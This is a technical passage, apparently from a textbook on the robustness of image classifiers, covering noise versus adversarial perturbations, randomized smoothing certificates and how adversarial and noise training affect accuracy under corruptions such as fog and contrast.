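The noise is twice as large as the adversarial perturbation in $L_2$ but moves the score only a fiftieth as far, because most of its effects cancel. The effects of random erasure cancel less completely. It removes a tenth of the evidence on average, and the worst erasure of the same size does ten times as much damage. A real obstacle covers one connected area, so its effect depends on where the matching pixels are. If they cluster on the pedestrian's head and shoulders, an ordinary signpost in front of them could do nearly as much damage as the worst erasure.

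### Why random changes have to be larger

Changing the image along the weight vector can lower this detector's score by 1 for every unit of $L_2$ length, so the nearest error is 5 units away. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction typically has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length along any given line. With 10,000 pixels that is 1/100, so a random change has to be about 500 units long to cause an error. This is about 5 per pixel, far outside the pixel range of −1 to 1.

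Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had already shown a clear gap between robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the result to nonlinear networks and to attacks that are only partly random. They let the attacker search for the best change, but only among combinations of $m$ random directions. If $r^*$ is the smallest change of any kind that alters the label and $r_m$ the smallest one available to this attacker, then

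$$\|r_m\|_2 \approx \sqrt{d/m}\;\|r^*\|_2 .$$

A change restricted to a single random direction ($m = 1$) has to be larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$ than one made with complete freedom ($m = d$). An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as large as the smallest one, which may still be invisible. Fawzi and colleagues built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Restricting the change to combinations of these words corresponded to a factor of about 15, but the altered photograph still looked the same as the original, and it received a different label.

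The result holds with high probability over the choice of directions. The constants are loose for a single direction. With one flat boundary, the theorem guarantees with 90% probability only that the factor lies between about $0.3\sqrt{d}$ and $33\sqrt{d}$, but this range narrows quickly as $m$ grows.

For a nonlinear network, the boundaries between the correct class and nearby classes must also be smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. The curvature times the distance to the boundary must stay below a limit proportional to $m/d$, so the condition is strictest for purely random noise in large images.

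They tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each and $m$ as small as $d/100$. On average, the changes needed were within 10% of the prediction. Two-dimensional slices through the networks' decisions also looked flat enough for the theorem at $m = d/1000$. These results support the formula well for partly random attacks, but they are weaker evidence for the $\sqrt{d}$ factor, which concerns $m = 1$. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later extended the analysis in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only some pixels and Gaussian noise correlated between pixels.

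### From an error rate in noise to a distance

The same geometry can be used in reverse, to infer from errors in noise how close adversarial perturbations must be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started with a flat boundary. Suppose it lies at distance $t$ from an image, and the tester adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate is therefore

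$$\mu = \Phi(-t/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative for error rates below one half, so the distance is positive.

The errors of a real network can form a region $E$ of any shape. To cover every shape, Ford and colleagues used a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Imagine widening $E$ by adding every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an error. Of all regions with the same error rate $\mu$, one with a single flat boundary gains the least probability from this widening. Moving a flat boundary closer by $\varepsilon$ raises its probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma)$, so for a noisy image $x'$ and any region $E$,

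$$\mathbb{P}\big(x' \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of } E\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

When $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. At least half of the noisy images therefore lie within this distance of an error, whatever the network's architecture or training.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the distance is $0.1 \times 2.33 = 0.23$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} = 38.8$. The network labels 99% of these noisy images correctly, but for at least half of them, a further change about 170 times smaller than the noise can cause an error.

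The theorem concerns the distance to the nearest error from a noisy image, not from the clean one. Suppose a network makes errors only on images more than 38.96 away from the clean image. The length of the noise varies by only about 0.07 around 38.8, so about 1% of the noisy images would be errors, and a typical noisy image would be about 0.16 from the nearest error. The clean image would still be almost 39 away from the nearest error. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but only measurements can rule it out.

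### How closely real networks follow the bound

Ford and colleagues made both measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each clean image, they found the noise level that gave the network a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to those expected for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than expected.

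They then drew 1,000 noisy versions of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy image to the error PGD found was close to the upper limit set by the theorem. Increasing this distance substantially would therefore require fewer errors in noise. However, PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter and farther below the limit.

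A photograph of a panda shows how the flat-boundary estimate can both work and mislead. With noise of standard deviation 0.08, an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of the photograph "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error 0.246 away from the clean photograph, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, the network would label about 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Either the network mistook noisy copies for indris much more often than for poodles, or the indri boundary was strongly curved. An estimate based only on the poodle errors would have put the nearest error about ten times too far away.

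Networks for handwritten digits are an exception to the general pattern. Ford and colleagues examined one that was robust to small adversarial perturbations but less accurate on noisy images than an ordinary network. The robust network seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, so its response was far from linear.

The link also provides a simple check on claimed defences. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published defences that relied on masked gradients, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and random resizing. None improved accuracy in noise. Masking cannot distort this check because it needs no gradients. Failing it is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that a defence is ineffective, because the digit network became more robust to small perturbations while its accuracy in noise fell.

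### What sampling cannot establish

A tester can use the formula instead of attacks only for short distances. Showing that the nearest error is far away would require showing that errors in noise are very rare, which takes too many samples.

Suppose a network makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were 0.1%, the probability of such a clean record would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a flat boundary would then be at least this far away:

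| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $10^{-3}$ | 0.31 |
| 3 million | $10^{-6}$ | 0.48 |
| 3 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 0.60 |

Multiplying the number of trials by a million increases the distance by less than a factor of two. A distance of 3.0 is 30 standard deviations, which corresponds to an error rate of about $10^{-197}$, and confirming that rate would take more than $10^{197}$ trials. Boundaries that aren't flat can make errors even harder to find with noise, because a very small region of errors can lie close to the image and still contain almost none of the noise samples.

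Stronger noise reduces the number of trials needed. With $\sigma = 1$, a distance of 3.0 is three standard deviations, and about 2,200 trials without an error would be enough. But the network would then have to recognize a pedestrian in noise whose standard deviation equals the full range from black (0) to white (1).

### Between the average and the worst case

In many uses, engineers need to know that errors are rare enough on every image, not that none exist. Probabilistic robustness measures this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for one image as the probability that the network's answer stays correct under a random change within a given limit. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most changes instead of all of them. For a whole test set, the measure can be written as

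$$R_\rho = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big) \le \rho\,\Big],$$

the share of images on which the probability of an error is at most a tolerance $\rho$.

Suppose network A fails on 1% of the random changes to every image, while network B always fails on one image in a hundred and never on the others. Both have an average-case robustness of 99%. If the tolerance is 2%, meaning a network passes on an image when it fails on at most 2% of the changes, A passes on every image and B on 99% of them. With a tolerance of 0.1%, A passes on none and B still passes on 99%. At a tolerance of zero, the measure differs from worst-case robustness only by excluding errors that have zero probability. The result also depends on the distribution of the changes, so "99.9% robust" is incomplete unless the tester specifies that distribution.

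### Estimating rare errors

Small tolerances again require many random trials. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks the estimate of how often the network fails into a series of easier estimates of how often it comes closer to failing. For a classifier, closeness to failure is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so a value of 0 or more means an error.

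1. Draw, say, 10,000 random changes and calculate how close each one brings the network to an error.
2. Keep the closest 10% and use the weakest of them as the new minimum level.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the shares that survived each round.

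If three rounds each keep 10% of their samples, and 4% of the last group are errors, the estimated error rate is $0.1^3 \times 0.04 = 0.00004$. Multiplying the shares gives a probability because the random moves in step 3 follow the original distribution above the current level. An ordinary adversarial attack also moves towards errors, but it doesn't estimate how rare they are.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had found that the network violated 172 of the 500 properties it was supposed to satisfy. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ordinary sampling missed eight even with ten billion samples. A typical run took about 3 seconds instead of 3 minutes. On an image classifier with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with ordinary sampling wherever errors were common enough to compare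 the two. The rarest errors can't be checked this way, and the estimate can be biased if the small random steps move through the images too slowly.

The method needs a lower limit at which to stop, because it would otherwise run forever on a network without errors. In one experiment the limit was $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. With that limit, a search on the linear detector with noise of 0.1 would stop and report an error rate of zero, since the true rate is about $10^{-545}$. A chosen change of just over 0.05 per pixel would still defeat the detector. The method suits sensor noise, which is not chosen to cause errors, but Webb and colleagues warn that it may miss errors like these and is less suitable when an effective attacker is present.

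### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes constructive use of the link. Instead of asking whether an existing network is robust, it builds a new classifier from the network's answers under noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, run the network on each and return the most common label. If the most common label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change shorter than

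$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

in $L_2$ can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network labels 99% of the copies "pedestrian" and 1% "cyclist". Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.33$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$ and $R = 0.25 \times 4.66 = 1.16$.

The proof again comes down to a flat boundary. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by that amount. Nothing is known about the network except that it labels 99% of the original cloud correctly. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst network consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. After the shift, it labels a share of

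$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

correctly. With only two classes, the label keeps its majority as long as this share exceeds one half, which requires $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 1.16$. Any other network with the same 99% does at least as well.

The formula is nearly the same as that of Ford and colleagues. Theirs gives a maximum distance from typical noisy images to the original network's nearest error, whereas this one gives a minimum distance from the image under test to any change in the smoothed classifier's answer. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a car that runs the network once per frame gets no protection from it.

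Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius they could certify is about $3.8\sigma$. For the linear detector with $\sigma = 0.1$, that limit is 0.38, although the nearest error is 5 away.

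Larger radii require stronger noise, which costs accuracy. Cohen and colleagues measured this on 500 ImageNet photographs, with networks trained on noisy images. The table lists each radius beside the noise level that served it best:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% at radius 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 |
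| 1.00 | 44% | 12% at radius 3.0 |

These radii are small by the standards of $L_\infty$ tests. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_2$ length of about 12. A radius of 1.16 covers a change of less than one brightness level to every value, or about nine levels to only 1,000 values. The results were still an advance in 2019, because no other method could certify networks on full-sized ImageNet photographs.

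Certification took 110 seconds per image. The vote alone needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about two metres, but it declined to answer for 12% of the images. An attacker may also be able to make the classifier abstain, rather than give a wrong answer, by making the votes nearly equal. The car needs a safe response to that too.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method with deterministic guarantees, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. That standard is stricter than the one applied to the rest of a car's safety evidence, much of which is statistical. The number of network runs smoothing needs is a more practical obstacle, and lowering the false-certificate rate increases that number.

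*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that smoothing was designed for classification. An object detector returns a varying number of boxes, so taking the most common label across the noisy copies isn't enough. A guarantee for pedestrian detection has to specify how to match the boxes.

### Where the link stops

The results of Ford and Cohen concern Gaussian noise and $L_2$ distance. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) explains that smoothing guarantees the answer stays the same under additive perturbations. Any altered image is the original plus some difference, so in principle a certificate covers fog or occlusion if the difference is small enough, but it rarely is. For example, blacking out a 50 by 50 patch of mid-grey pixels in a colour image changes the image by an $L_2$ distance of about 43, far beyond the largest radius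 in the table above.

Haze shows why the distance to the nearest error can't fill the gap. Take two versions of the linear detector, each with a score of 5 and weights of ±0.01. They have the same error rate in Gaussian noise and the same distance of 5 to the nearest error. The first has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative weights, and the second has 4,500 positive and 5,500 negative ones. Now mix every pixel with bright haze of value 0.8, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of haze:

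$$s' = (1-\varepsilon)\,5 + 0.8\,\varepsilon \sum_i w_i .$$

The first detector's weights sum to zero, so its score shrinks but stays positive until the haze hides everything. The second detector's weights sum to −10, so its score is $5 - 13\varepsilon$ and it fails once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.38. No test with Gaussian noise or $L_2$ attacks at this image could have distinguished the two detectors.

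Blur removes fine detail first, so its effect also depends on how the weights are arranged across the image. But rearranging the pixels together with their weights does not change the effect of Gaussian noise or an $L_2$ attack.

Researchers have extended smoothing to other norms and to geometric transformations, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*. These extensions use other kinds of randomness suited to the modification, and a certificate for Gaussian noise doesn't automatically cover those cases.

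Gaussian noise can fall outside the theory once the noisy image is compressed. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when the program added the noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published files, which store the noisy images as JPEGs. People could hardly see the difference. A tester who wants to apply the formulas therefore has to add the noise immediately before the image enters the network, and a good result on that test doesn't guarantee a good result on images compressed by a camera.

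## What training against one family does to the others

The two linear detectors in the haze example withstood Gaussian noise and $L_2$ attacks equally well, but only one failed in haze. A training experiment can show whether deep networks behave the same way. Researchers train two networks with the same architecture on the same images, but add modifications from one family when training the second. They then test both networks against every family. If the second network also does better than the first against a family it was not trained on, robustness has transferred.

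Comparing two ready-made networks is less direct, because they usually also differ in size, data and training settings. Training experiments aren't perfectly controlled either, because training on modified images often lowers accuracy on clean ones, and a network that recognizes fewer clean images will usually recognize fewer foggy ones too.

### Adversarial training as an algorithm

Ordinary training runs the network on a batch of labelled images, calculates the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Adversarial training adds an attack to each round:

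1. Use FGSM or PGD to find a harmful change to each image in the batch, within the perturbation budget.
2. Run the network on the changed images and calculate the loss with the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.
4. Take the next batch and compute new changes, because the old ones were aimed at the old weights.

As a formula, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the worst loss within the budget:

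$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Noise training replaces the maximum used in adversarial training with an average over random changes. It takes hardly more computation than ordinary training, whereas training against a one-step attack roughly doubles the computation and training against a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven.

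### Conflicting results on natural corruptions

Researchers disagreed for several years about whether adversarial training helps against natural corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that it did considerable harm on ImageNet-C. Ford and colleagues had found a gain on CIFAR-10-C, the corresponding benchmark for the small CIFAR-10 photographs. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, then varied the budget and got both results:

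| Source | Benchmark and network | Norm and budget in training | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$, published network | 39.2% | 29.1% |
| Rusak and colleagues | ImageNet-C, ResNet-152 | $L_\infty$, published network | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Ford and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, Wide ResNet | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 76.3% | 80.9% |
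| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | $L_\infty$, 1/255 | 74.6% | 82.7% |
| Kireev and colleagues | CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-18 | $L_2$, 0.1 | 74.6% | 83.4% |

Much of the conflict comes from the perturbation budget. Earlier studies mostly used published networks, whose developers had chosen the budget to resist attacks. A budget of 8/255 is standard for that purpose but too large for natural corruptions, at least on this ResNet-18.

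Training with a larger budget helps a network keep more of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, but it lowers the clean accuracy itself. Kireev's ordinary network was 95.1% accurate on clean images and 74.6% on corrupted ones, so it kept 78% of its accuracy. With a budget of 1/255, it kept 89% of a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Budgets of 8/255 hardly raise the share further but lower clean accuracy much more. Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 at 8/255 with standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only 83.8%, and it kept 91% of that, reaching 76.2% on CIFAR-10-C.

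The same 2025 study compared five versions of adversarial training, all at 8/255. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C ranged from 69.0% to 76.7%, in the same order as their clean accuracy. The study gives no corruption result for an ordinary network, but the 74.6% measured for one in 2021 falls within that range. So at this budget, whether adversarial training helps or hurts accuracy on corrupted images can depend on the method.

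The budget doesn't fully explain the difference in results. Ford and colleagues also tested a network trained at 8/255, and it gained 4.6 points, while Kireev's lost 0.8. Kireev and colleagues point to the different architecture and training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different lists of corruptions.

A small budget also doesn't help much on larger photographs. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the best $L_2$ budget raised accuracy under corruption only from 47.5% to 48.4%. In Rusak's comparison, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy and also reduced the share of that accuracy it kept under corruption, from 52% with ordinary training to 48%. Nobody has established why the benefit is so much smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

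Handwritten digits are another exception. The robust digit network that rounds each pixel towards black or white was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. With pepper noise (random black pixels), the robust network was 27.5% accurate and the ordinary one 81.4%.

### How a tiny budget can help against a large corruption

An $L_2$ budget of 0.1 is at most about a tenth the size of typical CIFAR-10-C corruptions. Training with it can still help because the noise a network tolerates grows in proportion to the distance to the nearest error, if the boundary is flat. If training moves that error to a distance of 0.1, the network reaches a 1% error rate at a noise level of 0.1/2.33, or 0.043. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this noise has an $L_2$ length of about 2.4, which is 24 times the budget.

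Kireev and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism applies to other corruptions, though they note that this case is more complicated because the corruptions differ in kind from the changes used in training. They chose each budget by its score on the same 15 corruptions they reported, which could have inflated the results. When they chose it using four other corruptions, they got the same budget in every case but one, and in that case the reported accuracy didn't change.

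Adversarial training can also make a network's confidence more accurate, which matters when a car's software uses that confidence to decide which detections to ignore. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. On CIFAR-10-C, $L_\infty$ training with a budget of 1/255 reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points. On ImageNet-100, the gap rose from 10.0 to 12.4 with $L_\infty$ training and fell slightly, to 9.4, with $L_2$ training.

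### Gains and losses that cancel

The averages conceal large differences between corruptions. These are some of the accuracies that Kireev and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10-C after training with different $L_2$ budgets:

| Corruption | No attack in training | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
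| Frost | 80.6% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Mean of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

The last network makes four times as many errors in fog as the first, but their means are almost the same, so a report that gave only the mean would make them look equally robust. Even a budget of 0.1, which is the best on average, nearly doubles the errors in fog. For a car, better results on JPEG compression may not justify that increase.

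Adversarially trained networks also lost accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions in the other experiments. In the most severe fog on CIFAR-10-C, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 44% accurate, compared with 77% for the ordinary one. On ImageNet-C, accuracy in fog fell with adversarial training from 49.1% to 4.6% for ResNet-152 and from 45.8% to 5.8% for ResNet-50. Fog and contrast together account for about half of the ten-point drop in each network's mean accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 also had an extra denoising layer, so training may not explain the whole drop for that network.

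An average over corruptions can even make a strong effect look like none. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They divided accuracy on modified images by accuracy on clean images, so a score of 1 means no loss. Training with PGD had these effects:

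| Modification | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

PGD training changed the scores for noise, blur and contrast by 0.12 to 0.16, although the mean stayed the same. Laugros and colleagues conclude from the unchanged mean that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent, but independence would have left the individual scores roughly unchanged too. The gains and losses cancelled in the mean because of which ten modifications they tested. They included only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on one kind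 also protected against the others. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur, so the same network might have looked more robust there.

### What noise training does to the other families

Rusak and colleagues further trained a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. A standard deviation of 0.5, half the brightness range, worked best. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Part of this gain was expected, because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and two similar types of noise. On the benchmark's other corruptions, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, so some of the robustness transferred.

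The transfer was uneven. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% under glass blur, from 45% to 55% under pixelation, and from 53% to 62% under JPEG compression. It rose by only two points in snow, fell from 46% to 44% in fog, and stayed at 39% under reduced contrast.

Earlier attempts at noise training had given weaker or no transfer, and one reason seems to be the share of clean images in training. Gaussian noise in many dimensions has almost the same length every time. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 puts nearly every image about 2.8 units from the original, so a network trained only on noisy images seldom learns to handle smaller changes. Kireev and colleagues found that such a network had its lowest loss just below the noise level used in training and a higher loss on clean images. Adversarial training didn't have this problem, because the attack can make any change within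 the size limit.

Training on a mix of noisy and clean images gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than training on noisy images alone. On ImageNet-100-C, a network trained entirely on noisy images was 46.7% accurate, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 47.5%, while one trained on half noisy and half clean images reached 55.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, the all-noisy network reached 80.5% and the half-noisy one 85.0%, but the two were trained with different noise levels, so the clean images may not account for the whole difference.

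File compression explains some of the remaining disagreement about fog. Training an ImageNet network on noise lowered its accuracy in fog from 60% to 54% when Ford and colleagues added the fog in memory, without compressing the images afterward. On the benchmark's published JPEG files, which Rusak and colleagues used, the noise-trained and ordinary networks were both about 52% accurate. Compression had lowered the ordinary network's accuracy more, which hid the harm from noise training. Noise training might therefore reduce accuracy on raw camera images of fog even if it doesn't on the standard benchmark.

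### From noise to attacks

The geometry of flat boundaries implies that noise training should also help against adversarial perturbations, and it does, by a small amount. Rusak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet networks with very small budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | $L_2$ budget 0.12 | $L_\infty$ budget 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
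| Adversarial noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial training | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level, too small to store in an ordinary image file. The usual budget of 8/255 is 31 times larger. Laugros and colleagues attacked with budgets of about 1 to 13 brightness levels and found no benefit. Their network had trained on all ten modifications in the table above, including Gaussian noise, but under white-box PGD it kept only 1% of its clean accuracy, against 0% for the ordinary network. The two results are compatible because training on noise moves the nearest errors only slightly further away, so an attack with a realistic budget still reaches them.

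The third row of the table covers an intermediate kind of noise. A second network learns to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier, but it must draw each pixel's value independently, so the noise can't form a pattern across the image. Gaussian noise needed an $L_2$ length of 39.0 to make the ordinary ResNet-50 fail on half of the images, while this adversarial noise needed only about 16.

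Training on adversarial noise nearly doubled the tolerance to noise compared with ordinary noise training, but it barely helped against the other families. The length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error rose to 74.8 after ordinary noise training and to 136.7 after training on adversarial noise. Accuracy on the other corruptions rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%, and accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack from 28.1% to 28.6%. A large improvement in a noise test therefore doesn't imply a similar improvement elsewhere.

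### Fine and coarse changes

Spatial frequency may explain the repeated losses in fog and contrast. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as the texture of a jacket. A study by Yin and colleagues, which Rusak and colleagues cite, linked the frequencies in each corruption to the robustness of differently trained networks.

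In a row of four pixels with the values 100, 104, 120 and 124, the coarse pattern is a difference of 20 between the averages of the left and right pairs, and the fine pattern is a difference of 4 within each pair. If each pixel then gets noise with a standard deviation of 10, the noise in the difference between the two averages also has a standard deviation of 10, half the size of the coarse pattern. The noise in the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 14, more than three times the size of the fine pattern. A network trained on such images does best by relying on coarse patterns and ignoring fine ones.

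Reducing the contrast changes mainly the coarse patterns. If $m$ is the mean brightness and $c$ the share of contrast that remains, the modified image is $x' = m + c(x-m)$, and the change is

$$x' - x = -(1-c)(x-m).$$

Lowering a photograph's contrast is equivalent to adding a faint negative of it. Most of the variation in a photograph is coarse, so most of this change is coarse too. Fog also makes coarse changes, by adding broad bright areas. If training against fine changes makes a network depend more on coarse patterns, it should do better under noise, pixelation and compression, and worse in fog and at low contrast.

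Kireev's results on CIFAR-10-C fit this well. The network with an $L_2$ budget of 0.1 gained 36 points under Gaussian noise, 13 under pixelation and 11 under JPEG compression. It also gained 3 to 21 points under the four kinds of blur, as one would expect of a network that depends less on fine detail. It lost 11 points in fog and 13 at low contrast, and these losses grew steadily as the budget increased.

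Frequency explains the results for adversarially trained networks on ImageNet less well. Accuracy under defocus blur fell from 45.1% to 22.1% for ResNet-152 and from 38.7% to 21.4% for ResNet-50, although blur removes the fine detail that these networks should have learned to ignore. ResNet-50 also became less accurate in Gaussian noise. Its loss of clean accuracy may explain part of this, but frequency alone doesn't. Frequency also doesn't explain why Laugros's networks were less robust to translation, which moves fine and coarse patterns alike.

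The results for contrast may also have a simpler explanation. Reducing an image's contrast to a tenth shrinks every difference between its pixels to a tenth. A network that has learned to ignore small differences may then ignore the object too, whatever its frequency. The experiments so far don't separate this explanation from the one based on frequency, but lowering the contrast of fine and coarse patterns separately could.

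The losses in fog and at low contrast can also be at least partly avoided. AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that normalizes clean and attacked images separately inside the network. On CIFAR-10-C, a network trained this way was 82.9% accurate on average and 88.2% accurate in fog, about the same in fog as the ordinary network, though it still lost eight points at low contrast. Rusak and colleagues combined noise training with stylized images, which keep a photograph's shapes but replace its textures with those of a painting. On ImageNet-C, this raised accuracy from 46% to 57% in fog and from 39% to 53% at low contrast. Training against fine changes therefore needn't make a network worse against coarse ones if the training images also vary in other ways.

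All these networks label whole photographs, and none is a large network pretrained on captioned images. Kireev and colleagues cite evidence that such pretraining improves robustness to natural corruptions, though Kim and colleagues found CLIP transformers unusually sensitive to Gaussian noise. Whether adversarial training would reduce the pretrained networks' accuracy in fog by as much is an open question.

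### Trade-offs between norms

Robustness to one kind of adversarial perturbation can also fail to transfer to another. For example, images might each have one strong pixel and 1,000 weak ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. If there is a pedestrian, the strong pixel is +1 and each weak pixel is +0.02; otherwise, these values are −1 and −0.02.

An attacker with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.04 can change all the weak pixels of a pedestrian image from +0.02 to −0.02 but can barely affect the strong one. An attacker with an $L_1$ budget of 2, which limits the sum of all changes, can change the strong pixel of an image without a pedestrian from −1 to +1. Both attacks produce the same image, with a strong pixel of +1 and weak pixels of −0.02. The right answer is "pedestrian" in the first case and "no pedestrian" in the second, so no network can withstand both attacks. It would have to rely on the strong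 pixel to resist the $L_\infty$ attack and on the weak ones to resist the $L_1$ attack.

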